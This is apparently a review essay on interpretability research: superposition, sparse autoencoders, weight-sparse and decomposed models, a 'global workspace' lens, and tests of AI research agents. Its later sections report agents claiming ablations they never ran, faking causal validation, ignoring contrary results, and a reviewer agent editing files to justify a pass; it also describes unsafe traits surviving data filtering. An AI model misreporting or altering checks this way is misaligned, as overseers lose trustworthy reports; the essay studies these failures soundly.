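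Sutton also says in the essay that the contents of minds are endlessly complex, and that researchers should stop looking for simple ways to think about them. This is awkward for anyone hoping that interpretability will find the concepts it needs. The advice is sensible for someone building an AI system, who can let the system learn the contents and never look at them, but interpretability researchers have to look because they want to explain those contents. At most, they can apply the advice to their tools by training an explainer, as Steinhardt proposes, instead of designing one by hand.

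### Whether capabilities research now needs new ideas

Some prominent researchers think that scaling the current approach will not be enough. Yann LeCun, who helped invent convolutional networks, calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence (*For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*, Alliancy, September 2026). One of his arguments is that a teenager learns to drive after about ten hours of practice, a point Sutskever repeats in the 2025 interview.

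Sutskever calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. During the age of scaling, companies all followed the same recipe because it reliably turned money into better models. He thinks another hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but would not transform everything, and that the field is returning to research, now with very large computers. He considers the most fundamental problem to be that models generalise much worse than people do.

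He compares a model to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. Another student practises for 100 hours, does nearly as well, and will probably have the better career. He suspects that developers make the problem worse without meaning to, by designing training tasks that resemble the tests on which they want to look good. (He also runs Safe Superintelligence, a company that is betting on new ideas and has less money for computation than its rivals, so he has reason to hope that ideas matter more.)

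Capability scores through 2026 show little sign of a stall. Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to its data insight of September 2026. A better test of Sutskever's complaint is ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive environments that people can solve completely. When ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best model scored about 0.5%. In September, the foundation reported 62.7% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on its standard set-up. Problems with how models generalise may remain, but six months of work on broadly the current approach produced a large gain on a test designed to expose them.

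These scores do not show what caused the improvement, and some possible causes support the premise more than others. Ho observes that capabilities rose over roughly the year before he wrote without much growth in training computation. He thinks better data is a more likely explanation than algorithms whose benefits grow with scale. Patel and Han attribute much of the last two years' progress to reinforcement learning. Improving data would mostly count as iteration. Reinforcement learning on reasoning was a new concept that developers then scaled up, and Sutskever hesitates to call even that second step scaling, since one could equally say that people found a more productive use for their computers.

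If he is right that ideas are now scarce, recognising the good ones could become harder too. He pointed out that researchers developed the transformer on no more than 64 GPUs from 2017, which he equated to about two of today's, and concluded that proving an idea doesn't require the largest computers. Patel replied that the transformer did not become famous straight away. He said people built on it as it succeeded at larger and larger scales, and that a company with fifty ideas has to find out which one is the next transformer. Gundlach and colleagues' measurements partly support Patel's objection. In their smallest-scale comparison, the transformer was about 8 times as efficient as the LSTM, but other ideas could start with a much smaller lead, or even behind.

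## What drove the main advances and reversals in interpretability

Interpretability researchers have seldom had a score that showed which ideas were good, as the loss did for the transformer. This makes it hard to tell whether the field has lacked ideas, as the first premise of the argument about AI assistants says, or something else. The field's main advances and setbacks since about 2016 are few enough to examine one at a time. In each case, researchers may have been waiting for an idea, an experiment that nobody had run, enough computation, or a way to measure whether a method worked.

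### Superposition in a network with known features

Many artificial neurons respond to several unrelated things. One well-known neuron in an image classifier responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Superposition would explain this, and the idea existed well before interpretability researchers tested it. In a paper circulated in 2016 and published in 2018, Sanjeev Arora and colleagues gave evidence that the vector for an ambiguous word such as "tie" is roughly a weighted sum of vectors for its separate meanings. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues noted that interpretability researchers had also speculated about superposition in earlier papers, but said they knew of no unambiguous demonstration of it in a neural network.

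The difficulty was that nobody knows a real network's features, so nobody can count them and compare the count with the number of neurons. Elhage and colleagues therefore made up the features themselves. Each input x is a list of n numbers, and each number stands for one feature, such as a floppy ear in a picture. A feature is zero with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network has to squeeze the list into a shorter list h of m numbers, and then recover the original from it:

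h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The network learns the weights W and the offsets b. Each column of W is the direction in which the network stores one feature. Training minimises the error in the recovered list, with each feature weighted by its importance Iᵢ:

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − xᵢ′)²

When a network has two dimensions for five features that are always active, it stores the two most important features at right angles and drops the other three. When each feature is absent 80% of the time, the network stores four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stores all five, spread out like the corners of a pentagon.

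An example with two features and one dimension shows the reason. The network can store the first feature as a positive number and the second as a negative one, so that h = x₁ − x₂. If x₁ is 0.8 and x₂ is 0, h is 0.8 and the outputs are 0.8 and ReLU(−0.8) = 0, which are both right. If x₁ is 0.8 and x₂ is 0.5, h is 0.3 and the outputs are 0.3 and 0, which are both wrong. Sharing the dimension therefore causes errors only when both features are active. If each is independently active with probability p = 1 − S, this happens with probability p², or for 1% of inputs when p is 0.1.

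The network could instead store one feature perfectly and always guess the average for the other. If the features are equally important and the shared arrangement uses no offsets, the expected losses are:

- p²/3 for sharing the dimension
- p/3 − p²/4 for dropping one feature

When each feature is active 10% of the time (p = 0.1), sharing is about nine times better (0.0033 against 0.031), but when features are always active (p = 1), it is four times worse. The better choice switches at p = 4/7. Elhage and colleagues found similarly abrupt switches in trained networks as they varied sparsity and importance.

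They also measured what share of a dimension each feature gets:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ(Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

Ŵᵢ is the direction of feature i, scaled to length 1. The numerator measures how fully the network represents the feature, and the denominator sums the overlap of every feature, including i, with that direction. In an opposite pair, the overlaps are 1 and 1, so each feature gets half a dimension. In the pentagon, they add up to 2.5, so each gets two fifths. Sharing dimensions causes some interference. When one feature is active, ReLU removes its effect on the two features on the far side of the pentagon, but about 31% of its value leaks to each neighbour unless a negative offset cuts it off. Large networks have room for many more features because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

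This episode depended on an experiment. The idea already existed, and the experiment took so little computation that anyone can reproduce the pentagon in an online notebook. A Redwood Research intern and a DeepMind scientist reproduced the basic results in time for their comments to appear with the paper. Elhage and colleagues didn't have a satisfactory definition of "feature" either. They considered three, worked with one they called slightly circular, and thought it probably important not to commit to a definition too early. Their contribution was to realise that one could settle the question in a system whose features were known in advance, which is a matter of research taste.

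The experiment showed that networks can use superposition, but not that language models do. Elhage and colleagues expected superposition to occur in real networks too, but were much less sure that the neat geometry would.

### Sparse autoencoders

Elhage and colleagues described two basic ways to deal with superposition. Developers could train networks that do not use it, or researchers could find the feature directions in an ordinary network after training. The second task is a standard one called sparse coding, which the neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field introduced in 1996 to study vision. They looked for a set of small image patterns that could be combined, a few at a time, to rebuild any patch of a natural scene. The patterns they found looked like edges at various angles, which many neurons in the visual cortex also respond to.

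A sparse autoencoder does this for the activations h of a language model:

f = ReLU(Eh + c)

ĥ = Df + d

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The list f records how active each dictionary item is, and each column of D is one item's direction. The first term of the loss penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises activity, so training favours dictionaries that describe each activation with few items. Many later versions limit or count the active items directly. The dictionary can have far more items than h has numbers. Google DeepMind trained dictionaries of about 131,000 items on one layer of Gemma 2 9B, where h has about 3,600 numbers.

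Elhage and colleagues expected that finding these directions in large models would be a massive engineering problem, because it meant breaking down a table of millions of neurons by billions of words into perhaps a thousand times as many directions as neurons. Progress was faster than that suggests. In the autumn of 2023, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere reported dictionaries of interpretable directions for small language models. By May 2024, Anthropic had trained a dictionary of 34 million directions on Claude 3 Sonnet, and OpenAI soon followed with 16 million on GPT-4. Google DeepMind's interpretability team named scaling sparse autoencoders to larger models and doing basic science on them as its two main goals.

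Once the toy model had made the problem concrete, researchers went from studying five invented features to studying a commercial model in about twenty months. For a while, this part of interpretability looked a lot like capabilities research, because progress came mainly from computation and engineering, and researchers could use a loss to judge whether each new version was better.

### Better scores without a better tool

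The scores measured how accurately a dictionary rebuilt the activations and how few features it needed. Researchers could compute both quickly, and successive designs improved them. But a dictionary can score well and still describe the model badly. For example, larger dictionaries split features, which is an obvious problem for anyone who thinks there is one correct set of features.

A less visible problem is feature absorption. Suppose a dictionary has one feature for formal English and another for contracts. Contracts are nearly always formal, so both features should be active on them. But the loss penalizes activity, so it is lower when the direction for contracts also includes formality and the formal-English feature stays inactive on contracts. A researcher relying on the labels would then conclude that the model doesn't represent contracts as formal. Better training won't fix this,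 because the dictionary with absorption has the lower loss.

Interpretability scores can also mislead. One common method has a language model label each dictionary item, tests how well the label predicts the item's activity, and averages the results over all items. In a 2025 progress update, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team point out that a useless dictionary could score very well on this measure. Nearly all its items would each respond to one particular pair of words, which is easy to label, while a small number of unreadable items reconstructed the activations. They recommend giving more weight to items that are active more often. When they changed the training loss to discourage items that are active very often, reconstruction got slightly worse, but the dictionaries were at least as interpretable as before by the weighted measure.

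To test whether dictionaries helped with anything outside interpretability, Smith and colleagues chose the task of detecting that a user wants help with something harmful. The training prompts included both harmful and ordinary requests. To make the task harder, the researchers added jailbreaks to some harmful prompts. They also wrapped some of the text in innocent instructions, such as to count its words, so that a prompt could look harmful without being so. They used 4,046 prompts for training and 1,014 for validation. Another 3,850 prompts came from other sources and used jailbreaks and innocent instructions that were not in the training data.

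Smith and colleagues then compared an ordinary linear probe, which uses a weighted sum of all the activations, with a sparse probe, which uses only one or a few dictionary items, on Gemma 2 9B. They expected sparse probes to do better on unfamiliar prompts, because a probe limited to a few meaningful items should be less able to fit accidental patterns.

Instead, the ordinary probe generalized better, with an AUROC above 0.999 even on the unfamiliar prompts. (AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one.) A probe on the best single dictionary item could not fit the training data. With about 20 items, sparse probes fitted the training data and did well on similar prompts, but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Further training of the dictionaries on chat data closed only about half the gap. Some of the relevant information was missing from the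 dictionary altogether. An ordinary probe trained on the rebuilt activations instead of the real ones lost 0.002 of AUROC on familiar prompts but 0.048 on unfamiliar ones.

The dictionaries did help the researchers find accidental differences between the two kinds of training prompt. One of the best items for separating them responded to question marks, because only the harmless prompts contained questions. The researchers removed this and similar accidents from the data, which helped the ordinary probe too, so the comparison somewhat understates what the dictionaries contributed. But Kantamneni and Engels (2025) could find such accidents without dictionaries. They also tested sparse probes in conditions that should have favoured them, such as scarce data or wrong labels, and found no consistent advantage. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes how promising early results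 kept disappearing when compared with those of a strong enough alternative method. It also suggests that reconstruction loss may be a poor proxy for performance on the tasks people care about.

Smith and colleagues concluded that dictionaries were unlikely to transform the field and that the field had probably overinvested in them. Their own team would stop prioritising basic research on dictionaries, though they still thought dictionaries were useful for exploring mysterious behaviour. They wanted future work to put much less effort into improving sparsity and reconstruction scores, which the team had spent months doing.

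Researchers had plenty of iteration and fast feedback, but they lacked a measure that tracked their goal. A better test was possible with fewer than 9,000 prompts and a linear probe, one of the field's oldest tools. Someone also had to decide what a dictionary should be good for and make a serious effort with the rival method.

One could still argue that a missing concept caused these problems. Smith and colleagues are unsure why the sparse probes failed. Their dictionaries may have missed or blurred the relevant features, or harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few features, in which case even a perfect dictionary would have done badly. They also doubt that there is a set of true concepts to find. A better theory of features might have warned researchers earlier, but they still don't have one, and the question arose from testing on a task.

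### Training networks with few connections

Another response was to train networks that have less superposition to begin with. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. With so few connections, a model has little room to spread a concept over many neurons.

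The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two ways of continuing a program. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well with everything outside it fixed at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than circuits with the same performance in ordinary models.

One task is to close quoted text with the right mark, single or double. The full circuit has 12 nodes (neurons or single channels for reading and writing) and 9 connections. An early layer produces two signals. One is active on any opening quotation mark, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head (a component that copies information from earlier in the text) uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second. The model uses this copied signal to choose the closing mark.

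*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* compares such circuits with a famous 2022 circuit that explains how a small language model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The 2022 circuit has more than two dozen attention heads of 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels in total, and leaves out the layers between the attention layers. The new circuits need about half a dozen channels and neurons for behaviour of roughly similar complexity. Gao acknowledges that the comparison is not quite fair, because his team built new models to be readable, whereas the 2022 researchers explained an existing one.

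The researchers could also use the circuits to make testable predictions. To close a nested list correctly, one model has to track how deep the nesting is. Its circuit averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text. If this is right, a long list should dilute the average and cause the model to treat the list as if it were not nested. The full network does make this mistake, as do ordinary models of similar ability. This is better evidence of understanding than a small circuit alone, because finding the circuit did not require knowing about the mistake.

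A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can be explained individually, which is not true of ordinary models.

The main obstacle is computation. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much of it as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues do not expect the approach ever to produce a frontier model. They have started to train sparse models alongside existing ones, with learned translations between the two, so that a change in the sparse model produces a matching change in the ordinary one. Elhage and colleagues listed training without superposition as an option in 2022 and warned about the computation it would require. Setting weights to zero is an old way of making networks smaller.

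But Gao and colleagues also partly support the premise about missing concepts. They say that removing superposition completely may require further conceptual progress, and they suspect that the lack of good basic units for describing a network is holding back automated interpretability. If so, those units would have to be developed before the automation, or at least alongside it.

### Taking weights apart

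Parameter decomposition is an attempt to supply new units. Goodfire, an interpretability company where several of its developers work, complains that a dictionary reveals a good deal about the structure of the data and much less about the model's computations. The alternative is to divide up the weights, which do the computing. Each weight matrix W becomes a sum of simple pieces:

W ≈ Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ

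Each piece outputs u_c in proportion to how far the incoming activations point along the direction v_c. Many different sets of pieces add up to the same matrix, so the method needs criteria for choosing among them. The original version, from early 2025, used three: the pieces should add up to the network's weights, as few as possible should matter for any given input, and each should be as simple as possible.

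*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) adds a fourth criterion, mechanistic faithfulness. It should be possible to remove the pieces that don't matter for an input in any combination without changing the output. Suppose one piece pushes an output up and another pushes it down by the same amount. Removing both changes nothing, so both would pass a test that removes all the supposedly unimportant pieces together. But removing only one would ruin the output, so the explanation left out something the network was doing.

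Nobody can test every combination of pieces to remove, so progress has come largely from better ways to sample them. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) reports that the first method was impractical because it required too much computation and was too sensitive to its settings, and replaces it with one that removes pieces at random. The 2026 method searches for the combinations whose removal does the most damage and trains the pieces to reduce that damage.

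The researchers used this method to decompose a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. In their comparison, the pieces were about as interpretable as the items of transcoders (relatives of sparse autoencoders that imitate a layer's computation) and less prone to splitting. The method also handled attention layers, which are difficult for dictionaries, and found computations spread over several attention heads. As a demonstration, the researchers edited the weights by hand to change how the model predicts emotions. The announcement post, also titled *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, calls the approach "more-or-less ready" for models that people care about.

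An outside test makes that look optimistic. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) applied the method to a single weight matrix in Gemma-2-2B, a model about thirty times larger. They showed a language model four passages on which a piece was active and a fifth that belonged to another piece, and asked it to find the odd one out. The method scored 0.20, the same as guessing, while their own method scored 0.62. Their method ties each piece to a feature in the activations and trains the pieces to reproduce the output of their own matrix, so the training signal doesn't have to pass through all the later layers. The comparison covered one matrix in each of three models, the largest of which was Qwen-3-8B. They also used their method to recover known steps of the 2022 circuit behind the Mary and John example, linking pieces from attention heads in several layers.

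Researchers rarely get the best results from a rival's method, so the 0.20 may be partly due to poor settings. More importantly, the two groups disagree about what counts as success. Cao and colleagues tried adding the objectives that make pieces safe to remove separately, but left them out because the effects on their own scores were mixed or negative. Bushnaq and colleagues consider being safe to remove separately a large part of what makes a piece a plausible mechanism. A decomposition could pass this test without being easy to label, or the reverse.

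Researchers have made faster progress in reducing the computation that decomposition requires. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) decomposed only the parts of a network that handle chosen inputs and left the rest in one large remainder. They extracted the part of a small model that handles CSS, the code that controls how web pages look, using about 7% of the computation used for the published decomposition of the same model. In a larger model, they removed or rewired memorised passages with negligible effects on other text.

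Parameter decomposition fits the first premise best of all these episodes. It proposes a new unit of analysis because its developers thought the old one was wrong. But most of the work since then has gone into reducing the compute it needs and making it stable, and two groups now have results that they would score differently. Bushnaq and colleagues began without strong assumptions about what a mechanism is, and noted in a footnote that one would first have to accept that real networks have true mechanisms. They specified some conditions a mechanism should satisfy and trained for those.

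### A theory from neuroscience and a new lens

In July 2026, Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* claimed that language models contain something like the part of the human mind that people can report on. The paper illustrates this with the human brain, which adjusts posture without awareness but can also hold a plan in mind and describe it. According to global workspace theory, many specialised processes in the brain work separately and unconsciously, and information becomes conscious when it enters a shared space that all of them can read from.

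Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for representations that a model is ready to put into words. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, starts from the effect that a small change in the activations at layer ℓ has on the final layer. They average this over positions in the text and over a thousand prompts:

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], with t′ ≥ t

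Multiplying an activation by this matrix and applying the model's usual output step gives a ranked list of words that, roughly, the activation tends to make the model output, now or later. The averaging matters because a representation may lead to a word for reasons specific to one prompt. The lens improves on the logit lens, an older tool that applies the output step directly to earlier layers and gives unreadable results.

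When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it just counted, but the lens also showed "halfway", "done", "thoughts" and "consciousness". They call the space of these representations the J-space. When they suppressed it, the model could still write fluently and draw simple inferences, but struggled with more complex reasoning. In safety tests, the lens sometimes showed words such as "fake", and removing those representations could make the model misbehave in ways it otherwise had not.

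Because the tool was designed to find things a model could say, the evidence for a workspace has to come from the other properties. In the theory, a workspace also holds only a little at a time, responds to instructions about what to think of, and supports many kinds of reasoning. Gurnee and colleagues report that the J-space has these properties too, which surprised them. They also tested a less obvious prediction. If a model reasons with representations of what it might say, then training what it would say when interrupted should also change how it behaves when it isn't interrupted. They trained a model to state ethical principles if someone stopped it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved even without interruption, and the improvement largely disappeared when they removed the new representations.

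Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that a language model has everything the theory attributes to the brain. A transformer has no feedback loops within one pass through its layers, and it is unclear whether representations compete for the workspace as sharply as they do in people. The lens also covers only concepts that fit in one token, and its results for roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise.

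The concept here was decades old, but researchers had lacked a suitable tool and the experiments to go with it. In its introduction to a set of outside commentaries, Anthropic says that a version of the theory developed by Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux inspired much of the work. The theory's traditional test for conscious information is whether a person can report it, and the researchers searched for this property first. The lens then let them examine the other properties in a model. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) mention several rounds of discussion with Jack Lindsey in May and June, while the report was still changing, partly in response to their questions. The neuroscientists therefore supplied the idea and some of the pressure to test it properly.

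### Old ideas and late tests

Sparse coding was 27 years old when researchers used it to produce the first widely noticed dictionaries for language models, and workspace theory had been around even longer. Superposition had been a known possibility for years before someone built a network to look for it. These examples are poor support for the premise that interpretability has mainly lacked concepts. More often, researchers had a usable concept but were slow to demonstrate it or to test whether the methods based on it worked.

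This account relies partly on hindsight, because in 2018 nothing marked out superposition as the one to borrow from the many ideas in neuroscience and mathematics. Choosing it and seeing how to test it took taste, though not a new concept. The list also leaves out old ideas that people borrowed without success, so it makes borrowing look more reliable than it was. Nor can it include concepts that nobody has thought of yet. If interpretability needs such a concept, the field might look just as it does now, with several partly successful methods and no agreement on how to compare them.

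## What AI agents have achieved in interpretability research

AI agents could help interpretability researchers a good deal if the researchers have more often been slow to test ideas than short of them. The third premise of the argument about AI assistants is that they handle repeated testing better than conceptual work. Researchers have now tried agents on interpretability often enough that *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, treats automation as one of six research orientations. How far these trials bear on the premise depends on how much the agent had to decide. In some, a person fixed the question and the agent only had to find a procedure, while in others the agent received a topic and had to come up with the hypothesis too.

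### Working on a question that someone else has set

*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent decide little except the procedure. The agent receives a concept, such as Portuguese or descriptions of clinical symptoms, and must submit the one item that best represents it in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary of 131,072 items for a layer of Gemma-2-9B-IT. To find that item, it writes short texts, up to 64 at a time, and learns either which items are most active on them or how active particular candidates are. A good agent writes texts that separate rival explanations. For example, a recipe full of "shall" can help distinguish an item that represents contracts from one that represents only the word "shall".

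The researchers compare this item with one that human experts chose, using texts the agent has not seen. The first score measures how prominent the item is among everything that is active when the model reads about the concept. If the agent's item has average rank r and the experts' item has average rank rₑ, then

Rank = 100 × 2rₑ / (r + rₑ)

The experts' item therefore scores 100. If its average rank is 10, an item with an average rank of 30 scores 50. The activation score is 100 × (2 × AUROC − 1), with negative values set to zero. AUROC measures how well the item's activity separates texts expressing the concept from controls, some of them deliberately confusing, such as English sentences about Portuguese. For the steering score, the researchers steer the model with the item, and GPT-4o rates from 0 to 4 how strongly the output expresses the concept. The score is the gain in this rating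 over the better of no steering and steering in a random direction, as a percentage of the full scale.

Tan and colleagues tested ten agent configurations on 20 concepts, three times each. These are the scores of the experts and four of the agents.

| | Rank | Activation | Steering | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experts' items | 100.0 | 98.9 | 57.8 | 85.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 74.3 | 92.9 | 30.3 | 65.8 |
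| Claude Opus 5 | 75.4 | 91.9 | 29.0 | 65.4 |
| Grok 4.6 | 67.2 | 90.1 | 31.5 | 62.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 46.9 | 83.4 | 20.5 | 50.3 |

The best agents came close to the experts at telling concepts apart but got only about half the experts' steering score. The steering comparison is slightly unfair to the agents, because some of the experts' items came from a public list of steering presets. The agents' interface reported activations and ranks, so they could not try steering before they submitted. The gap is good evidence that an item's activations are a poor predictor of its effects, but weaker evidence that an agent able to test those effects would miss them.

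More searching did not reliably produce better results. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote about 115 texts per investigation and came seventh overall, while Kimi K3 wrote about 39 and came first. Designing informative counterexamples and reading the measurements correctly mattered more. When investigating the concept of cats, Claude Opus 5 found an item with an activation of 33 on sentences about cats. It then tried "Copycat killer", which scored 44, and "Catalytic converter", which scored 25, and correctly concluded that the item detected the letters "cat". When investigating Portuguese, the same model wrote matching sentences in Portuguese, Spanish and English, a sensible test, but then submitted an item that was more active on the English sentence (4.5) than on the Portuguese one (3.8).

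GLM-5.2 made a similar mistake with clinical symptoms. Its item had an activation of 70 on a medical history that contained no symptoms, and the agent dismissed this as negligible in its report. When the researchers steered with the item, a request for a short self-introduction produced a rambling patient history. One would expect better models to make fewer of these mundane errors, and the models' overall scores did correlate strongly (0.80) with their positions on a general capability index.

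Other systems let the agent run more of the experimental loop. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes InterpAgent, which ties each hypothesis about a feature to a concrete test and keeps a record for people to audit. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) had an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 explain the parts of a circuit. A person supplied the task, 20 example prompts and the list of components. For each component, the agent proposed three to five hypotheses, chose experiments to distinguish between them, interpreted the results, and repeated the process until it settled on an explanation. It could check which tokens an attention head attended to, translate activations into likely words, or replace a component's activation with one from another prompt.

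The researchers tested the agent on six circuits with published explanations, and a second language model judged whether the agent's explanations matched them. On average, the agent made 14 tool calls per component over four or five rounds. It did fairly well, but so did the same model when it received a fixed batch of results and had to answer in a single step. Either the agent gained little from designing its own experiments, or comparing its answers with published ones fails to show what it gained.

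### Why a matching answer is weak evidence

Haklay and colleagues found several reasons to distrust the comparison, the simplest being that the agent may already have known the published answer. When they asked Claude, without any experiments, about the 2022 circuit behind the Mary and John example, it listed the attention heads by layer and number and described what each one does. The agent's reports had shown no sign of this knowledge, because the agent never mentioned recognising the task, mostly avoided the original paper's vocabulary, and got some components wrong. For another circuit, Claude could guess roughly the right algorithm from the task alone.

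To test how much the agent relied on its experiments, researchers mixed each true result with a scrambled version, where α was the scrambled share. Accuracy on the Mary and John circuit barely changed until α exceeded 0.7, then fell sharply. The agent therefore needed some real data, so memory alone can't explain its performance. Its steady accuracy at lower values of α could mean that it was remembering or that it could still detect the pattern through the noise.

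The published answers can also be wrong, or at least incomplete. One paper labelled a head in Pythia-160M a "previous-token head", meaning that it should attend mainly to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments did not consistently show this. When the researchers checked 150 ordinary texts, the previous token received the most attention only 42% of the time. An agent that reported this accurately would lose marks for disagreeing with the paper.

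Haklay and colleagues therefore tried a measure that needs no published answer. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's predictions. They swapped the weights that control which tokens a head attends to, and separately those that control what it copies, and treated the average change in the predictions as the distance between the two heads. A good grouping should put heads that are close by this measure in the same group. On a scale from −1 to 1, random groupings of five circuits scored between −0.28 and −0.18, the agent's averaged between −0.13 and 0.07, and the human experts' scored between 0.02 and 0.21. The agent had found some real structure, though usually less than the experts had. The experts' score of 0.02 on one circuit also suggests that their grouping was a doubtful standard. The measure does not test whether the agent's description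 of a group is right.

### Checking the work behind the report

Another approach is to check whether the agent did what it said it did. In the conference talk *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chenhao Tan calls the field a "dream problem" for research agents, because nearly all the experiments run on a computer and researchers can test causal claims by intervening on the model. He thinks that by 2025 the bottleneck had moved from running experiments to reviewing and trusting them. He describes an agent that claimed to have run ablations, experiments that remove part of a network to see what changes, when its code contained none. Agents also claimed causal validation based on checks that weren't causal. One "validated" a circuit by checking whether each component was on its own list of components.

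*The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) presents MechEvalAgent, an agent that reviews interpretability research by running the code. It checks whether the claims fit the evidence, whether the results reproduce, and whether the findings hold for new data or another model. The researchers tried it on 30 projects, ten done by people and twenty by agents. In ten of the agent projects, the agent was given a goal and a hypothesis from an established paper. In the other ten, it was given an open question, such as which circuits are involved in recognising sarcasm, and had to form its own hypothesis.

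More than 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check, and 80% failed at least one coherence check. These rates overstate the problems, because a project failed a check if any of three automated reviews failed it, and many failures involved only missing software. Human work also failed checks. For example, one published project reported tests against attacks but had not released the code for them.

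In more serious failures, agents drew conclusions that their own results didn't support. In a replication of the Mary and John circuit, an agent concluded that its results "strongly" supported the hypothesis, although it had calculated that the circuit achieved −4.2% of the model's performance. Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent was remembering the published finding. If so, the familiarity that helped Haklay's agent match the experts led this one to ignore its own data. Another agent, studying how models handle unanswerable questions, called a circuit important even though removing it did only 0.73 times as much damage as removing random parts of the model.

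MechEvalAgent caught 67 of the 87 problems that human reviewers found, and 51 that they had missed. It usually reviewed an agent's project in less than half an hour, while people took 2.2 hours on average. The full system agreed with the human reviewers over 80% of the time, compared with only about 45% for versions that could not run code. The human reviewers were three of the researchers themselves, with one per project, so a stricter panel might have found more problems. In early runs, MechEvalAgent sometimes edited the files it was reviewing so that it could justify a pass.

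Agents can therefore do much of the checking as well as much of the experimenting, so their careless reports are less of an obstacle than they first seem. But this kind of checking does not test whether the researcher chose the right question or the right units of analysis. Rerunning the code would reveal a missing ablation, but not that the researcher had divided the network into the wrong parts.

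### Agents that form their own hypotheses

Some agents have had more freedom. Goodfire asked an early version of its research agent, Scribe, to find interesting features in a model trained on DNA, using a sparse autoencoder for that model and the genome of a common bacterium. Scribe picked out several, including one that the company's researchers already knew about.

The most ambitious attempt is Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanist*. The user sets a topic, which can be as broad as improving the safety of language models through mechanistic interpretability. Four agents then take turns:

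- The hypothesis agent searches a map of about 13,000 interpretability studies and an index of 43 million papers from 26 fields, and proposes a behaviour, a mechanism or a use for one.
- The experiment agent turns the proposal into code, drawing on a library of 32 established methods.
- The verification agent checks that the reported numbers come from completed runs, and tests whether the conclusion survives a change of method, data or model.
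- If it does not, the iteration agent gets an independent review from GPT-5.4 and sends the work back to whichever of the first two agents has to fix it.

The paper's best-known claim concerns subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's outputs even though they never mention it. For example, a model trained on number sequences written by a model that prefers owls comes to prefer owls too. Mechanist tested whether a trait can also pass through data that shows the opposite behaviour. It trained a teacher model to give dangerous advice about laboratory work, kept only the answers that a filter judged safe, and trained a student model on those. The student gave unsafe answers to 48.6% of questions that combined text and images, compared with 18.3% for a student with an ordinary teacher. In a second experiment, a student trained on pictures from a model that favours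 bananas, with every banana removed, drew a banana as its favourite fruit 25.6% of the time, compared with 2.1% for the control.

If these results hold up, they matter for safety, because filtering training data would offer less protection than one might hope. They need an outside check, because the filter was itself a language model and may have let some bad advice through. The paper also gives the laboratory teacher's base model as Qwen3.5-9B in the main text but Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in the appendix. The discrepancy matters because the teacher and student start from the same base in the standard experiment.

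Mechanist's second discovery is what the paper calls a theory of belief. Suppose a prompt says that James believes the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, when it is really in New Jersey. A model may wrongly answer Los Angeles when asked where the final is, or New Jersey when asked where James thinks it is. In Pythia-1B, Mechanist found one attention head that matters for reporting beliefs and three that matter for reporting facts. Switching off the belief head reduced accuracy on belief questions from 86% to 34%. Switching off the three fact heads reduced accuracy on fact questions from 78% to 21% and raised accuracy on belief questions to 100%.

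That last number suggests a simpler explanation. Without the three heads, the model may just have stopped recalling the fact and repeated whatever the prompt said. In that case, the name "belief heads" would overstate the role of heads that determine whether the model copies or remembers. Strengthening the right heads did improve accuracy, by 15.3 points in a 410-million-parameter model but by only 3.5 points in a 2.8-billion-parameter one.

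It is also hard to say how much of this the system thought of by itself. The paper acknowledges that earlier work had already shown models confusing facts with people's beliefs. The paper usually credits Mechanist with the distinctions behind the theory, but in one place the researchers write that studies of human belief motivated "our distinction".

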